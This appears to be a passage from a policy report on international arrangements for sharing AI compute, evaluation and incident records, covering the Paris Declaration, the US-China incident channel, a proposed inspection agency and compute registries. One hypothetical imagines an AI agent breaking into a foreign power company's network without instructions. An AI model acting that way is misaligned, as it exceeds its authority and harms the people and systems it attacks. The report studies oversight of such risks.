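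Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious. They think that governments could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, but that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of between 10,000 and 100,000. Even at the bottom of that range, a cluster as efficient as run A1's would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

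## Choosing who runs the arrangement

Governments have five main candidates for running a joint record or some part of it. The Network of testing institutes is already operating, the US and China have agreed to open an incident channel, and a group of governments and companies has promised a public repository. An international agency with inspectors and a registry run by allies are still proposals. Publishing test scores takes little more than a website and an agreed format, but inspectors would need a treaty giving them the right to enter a suspected data centre.

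| | Network of testing institutes | Public repository | Allied registry | US–China channel | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies so far | Chip-making countries and close allies | Two governments | Potentially every state |
| Powers | None over developers | None | Members could refuse to export chips | None | Inspection, if a treaty grants it |
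| Data held | Test methods and some results | Non-sensitive findings | Chips, owners and locations | Notices of incidents | Declarations and inspection reports |
| Funding | Members' own budgets | None announced | Members, or a fee on chip sales | Each side pays for its own end | Dues from states |
| Likely time to start | Already working | One or two years | One or two years | Months | Many years |
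| Main protection against misuse | Small expert membership | Secrets never enter it | Common security rules | Very limited content | Treaty rules on staff and access |

The agency could do the most but would take the longest to create, while the bodies that could start soonest can't demand records from anyone. Governments will therefore probably begin with a weak operator, and they should make sure a stronger one can take over its records later.

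### The Paris Declaration

The promise of a public repository comes from the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads on a video call that day. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, they included the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares their policies and statistics.

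In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could include risk assessments, stress-test results, benchmarking tools and procedures for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

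The text doesn't specify a host, format, budget or date for the repository. It also doesn't define "non-sensitive" or assign anyone to decide which findings qualify. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make evaluation results more comparable, and the OECD took part in the call, so the Network or the OECD could plausibly become the host. The plan doesn't include compute or training records.

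The language on incidents is looser and does not require governments to send reports. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including cyber incidents, losses of control and early warning signs. They will also explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Developers make somewhat firmer promises. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building ways to shut down the models they control, even during training or internal use. They also promise to support independent evaluators, but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. A developer that already gives its chosen evaluators limited access could therefore reasonably claim to comply without changing anything.

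The governments on the published list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Others can still join. Early reports gave different numbers; BetaKit, for example, counted six governments and ten companies.

The list of signatories lacks the US and Chinese governments, Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Only four of the Network's nine countries signed. The European Commission did not sign either, and Al Bayan reports that no official EU representative took part in the call. The Commission's absence may be the most damaging to a joint record after those of the US and China, because it has the clearest legal right to obtain figures on compute.

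Critics have concentrated on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the voluntary standard's contents, but objected that such standards have failed before and that this one provides no regulators to follow up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

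The objection is fair, because the Belfer Center's researchers rarely found a documented company response to a serious finding. A public repository would at least make some failures visible, such as a signatory having published nothing by the end of 2027. The public can't tell when a company has ignored a confidential warning.

### The Hiroshima reports

The closest working example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 began the process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025 so that organisations could report how they were applying the code.

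Each organisation answers the same questionnaire, with seven sections on subjects such as identifying risks, securing models, managing incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers on its website. The first round, in April 2025, had answers from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

The framework therefore already has a host, a format and some of the most important developers, though no Chinese developer took part in the first round. Google reported under it despite not having signed the Paris Declaration, perhaps because the questions are less demanding. Organisations mostly describe their general procedures in their own words. The form doesn't require a compute total or a test score for a named model, and the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. Two developers can both answer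 that they test for cyber risks, even if one tests far more thoroughly.

Eighteen months passed between the code of conduct and the first reports. If the Paris repository took equally long, its first entries would appear in May 2028. The signatories could move faster by adding a few fields to the OECD's form, such as the model version, the test, the score and the safeguards in place. They should also list every evaluation they complete, including those whose results they withhold. Otherwise, if a government tested five models and withheld two alarming results, the repository would show only the three reassuring ones.

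### The Call for Control

On 22 September, seven weeks before the Paris meeting, another group of governments had asked for more in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Dutch government published the call with the support of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain.

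Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarises its three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to obtain expertise and trusted evaluations.
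- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new international body.

The new body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, so unlike the Paris repository, it would need access to confidential records. The Call leaves nearly everything else open, including whether the body could inspect companies, who would pay for it and what would happen to a state that refused to cooperate. The signatories ask UN members only to "consider" creating it and set no date for a decision.

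Stanciuc lists the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the countries that didn't sign the Call. The UK, France and Japan then signed the weaker Paris text, which cites the Call as part of its background. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. This suggests support falls when a text mentions an international body with power to verify, although the governments that didn't sign the Call may have had other reasons.

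### The US–China incident channel

Also in September, the US and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the two governments. The main difference is that the American version refers to super intelligence and the Chinese version to AI.

The agreement came out of trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. China's commerce ministry said in its account of the talks that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the dialogue. The two sides held the dialogue's first session during the talks and planned another by the end of November.

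Putting AI under the trade talks gives it senior attention and regular meetings, but also exposes it to other disputes, because the same officials negotiate tariffs and the current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026).

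A channel between governments could be useful even if it never carried a training record. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network without instructions, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether the US government had attacked them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

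In the same article, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, says nobody has publicly defined an "incident" under the agreement, which might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, or explained who would answer at each end. Wallstreetcn's Chinese commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* similarly calls for shared definitions of major risks and for rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and on the consequences of failing to report them.

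Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not publicly settle any of this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when negotiations would begin.

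The two sides had set 27 November for the next session of the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Bessent said earlier that month that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the planned session, Gilad Abiri also suggested in the Chinese business publication Caixin discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published an outcome, so it is unclear whether they met or what they decided.

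### What each government could send

Lee and Hedlin argue in Delo that neither government receives the necessary information from its own companies. Their argument applies even if the two governments agree on every definition. Neither can share information it doesn't have, so both would first have to collect it at home.

In the imagined attack on the power company, a developer in California would normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The state's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might not count. Even if the developer did report it, California would be allowed to tell the federal government but wouldn't have to. If Chinese officials called on the second day, they might know more about the attack than the U.S. government did.

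The limits aren't absolute. American officials could call the developer, and most large developers would probably answer. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect in January 2027. China's general cybersecurity rules already require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, but they mainly concern attacks on the operators' own networks and may not cover an AI agent that causes trouble abroad. Lee and Hedlin's point is therefore strongest for cases that the developer hasn't noticed or doesn't want to discuss.

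In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, which exchanged messages in a set format about events such as missile launches. An AI notice could similarly give the time of the incident, whether the developer had stopped it, the systems affected, the model version, and a technical contact. The two governments could agree on those fields before either passed a new law.

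The governments would also have to use the channel during a crisis. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Routinely sharing reports of minor incidents might make such refusals less likely, because the people on each side would already know each other.

### An international agency

An agency could collect records from many governments and send inspectors to check them. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one as part of a larger system, and its parts depend on each other:

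1. Each country regulates developers above a compute threshold. Its rules might include risk assessments, approval before large training runs and reports on how data centres are used.
2. An International AI Agency monitors these national systems and certifies those that meet a common standard.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certificate can't import advanced chips.
4. The US and its allies might also train frontier models together, in a partnership between governments and companies.

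The agency could leave most of the daily work to national regulators and focus on checking whether they did it properly. Civil aviation is similar, with a UN agency auditing governments' safety oversight while the governments supervise the airlines. This would keep the agency fairly small and reduce the number of trade secrets it held. Its inspectors would still need to check some developers directly, since a government might protect its own companies.

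Access to chips gives countries a reason to seek a certificate, but the incentive is weakest for China. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy with a licence, while China builds its own supply. He believes Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, an import ban would still hurt China, but each improvement in Chinese chips would reduce the agency's influence.

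The nuclear precedent also suggests a long wait. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its comprehensive inspections began only in the early 1970s. The IAEA now has about 180 member states and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, which pays for much more than inspections.

Comprehensive IAEA inspections apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect countries with little frontier AI most closely and the US and China least. If it reported a violation to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA can, either the US or China could veto the response.

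Inspectors can also misuse what they see. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information for its own purposes. An AI agency would handle secrets worth far more to competing companies than Iraq's were. It could reduce the risk by sending inspectors of several nationalities together, letting the host check their equipment, and using secure processors where possible. States would probably want to see those protections work on a small scale before giving the agency access to their most advanced data centres.

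### A registry of compute

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a global compute registry, which would be easier to create than a full inspectorate. It would need to record at least who owns large amounts of computing capacity and where it is. It wouldn't need test results, training data or model parameters, so a leak would do less damage, though the locations of large clusters could still help a spy or saboteur.

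Allies could begin without global agreement because few companies make advanced chips and their most important components. The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could together require records for most new chips as they leave the factory. The US rules on renting chips abroad might also help, because officials need to know who a cloud company's customers are to enforce them, and a registry would need the same information.

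Members could make reporting a condition of buying chips, but this power is open to abuse. The strongest member might use the registry to learn about foreign companies' plans or to withhold chips during an unrelated trade dispute. An independent office could reduce that risk by holding the detailed entries and giving governments only totals unless they showed a reason to ask for more.

An allied registry would cover Chinese-made chips poorly. To rule out a large undeclared cluster in China, inspectors would need Chinese production records, and China has little reason to give them to a registry that exists partly to restrict its chip supply. A global registry would therefore need terms that China could accept, such as equal access to entries and equal inspection of American factories. The US might refuse to join on those terms.

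### What the US and China say they want

The US government has fairly consistently objected to global regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it and the UK declined to sign a declaration that 61 countries supported, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Vice President JD Vance warned there that regulation could hold back the technology and said the US wanted to keep its lead. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

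Trump repeated the objection just before he met Xi in November. He told Asian and Pacific leaders that the US opposed strict regulation in any form, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. He announced the joint guardrails a day later. The two positions are compatible if the administration's main concern is who writes the rules. The US can leave a bilateral arrangement at any time, but other governments could outvote it in an international agency.

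The American argument has some merit for a joint record. Most frontier developers are American, so the US would supply most of the secrets and suffer most of the harm from a leak. Rules that slowed American companies while Chinese ones evaded them could also leave everyone less safe. But the argument applies much less to test settings, model version codes and incident notices, because sharing them has few drawbacks and doesn't limit what anyone may build.

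China's stated position is almost the reverse. Its officials usually call for a central UN role and more influence for developing countries. China signed the 2025 Paris declaration, and that July it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times.

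China's support for international institutions in principle commits it to very little. It hasn't publicly offered to open its data centres to foreign inspectors or to share compute records. A small reciprocal offer would be a useful test. For example, China and the US could tell each other every year how many training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP took place in each country. If one accepted and the other refused, governments would learn more about their willingness to cooperate than they do from speeches.

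The UK may try to connect these positions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI near the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. The G20 includes both the US and China, but its members can be slow to carry out a reporting promise, as they were with the derivatives repositories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supports closer technical cooperation and has stressed that countries may supervise models in different ways. Shared records would fit that position more easily than a single global rulebook would.

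### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and can't require one to do much. Their citizens still use the models and can be harmed when the models fail, as the breach of Australia's health data portal showed. These countries mainly need early warnings, trustworthy evaluations and someone to call.

A public repository would meet part of that need cheaply. Sierra Leone, for example, could read British test results without building its own institute. But the results might not apply to the languages its citizens speak or the products they use, and the repository would omit the most dangerous findings. These limits are why the Call for Control's request for expertise in every region matters. Shared funding for regional testers would let more countries check claims for themselves and add tests to the joint record that the large institutes don't run.

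Some of these countries hold records that others need. A country that hosts data centres can measure their power use and require the operators to identify themselves. ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, is based in the Netherlands. Trump has said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, host countries would eventually have less to contribute and less influence over the arrangement.

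Australia has so far avoided choosing one group. It signed the Call for Control in September and the San Francisco Declaration in November, then agreed to a separate AI dialogue with China later that month, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. Smaller countries may find this approach sensible while nobody knows which arrangement will last, but each extra forum takes staff, and a country with four AI specialists can't fill in a different form for each of five forums.

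### Starting with a small group

The number of agreements is one practical reason to start small. If every pair of members needs its own confidentiality arrangement, a group of *n* members needs:

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

If every pair of members signed its own agreement, five members would need 10 agreements, the nine governments that signed in Paris would need 36, and the 22 supporters of the Call for Control would need 231. A central body would need only one agreement with each member, but the members would first have to create it and trust it with their records.

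Small groups can also more easily agree on details and remove a member that leaks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began in the mid-1970s with seven governments and now has 48. Its founders included both the US and the Soviet Union, so a small group can include rivals.

The strongest objection to a small group is that it may leave out the countries that matter most. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the US had about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A group without either would have direct access to very little of the world's frontier compute. The founders might also write rules that suit themselves, and later applicants would have to accept those rules or stay out. Developers could also move sensitive work to countries outside the group.

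If the US government stays out, the European Commission can partly fill the gap, because EU law lets it demand compute and training records from American companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they train them. The first members might be the Commission, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Commission and South Korea have reporting laws, and all five belong to the Network and have staff who test models. They could begin with a linked index of developers, model versions and evaluations, and leave the sensitive records with whoever collected them.

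This group would still miss models that developers never offer in the EU, and it could confirm little about American or Chinese data centres. It would also remain vulnerable to US pressure, as the dispute over UK access showed. The members could make it easier for the US and China to take part by publishing the index's format and the conditions for joining, and by letting outsiders exchange single categories of record before applying for full membership. The US–China channel could then use the same codes for model versions and incidents, even if neither government joined.
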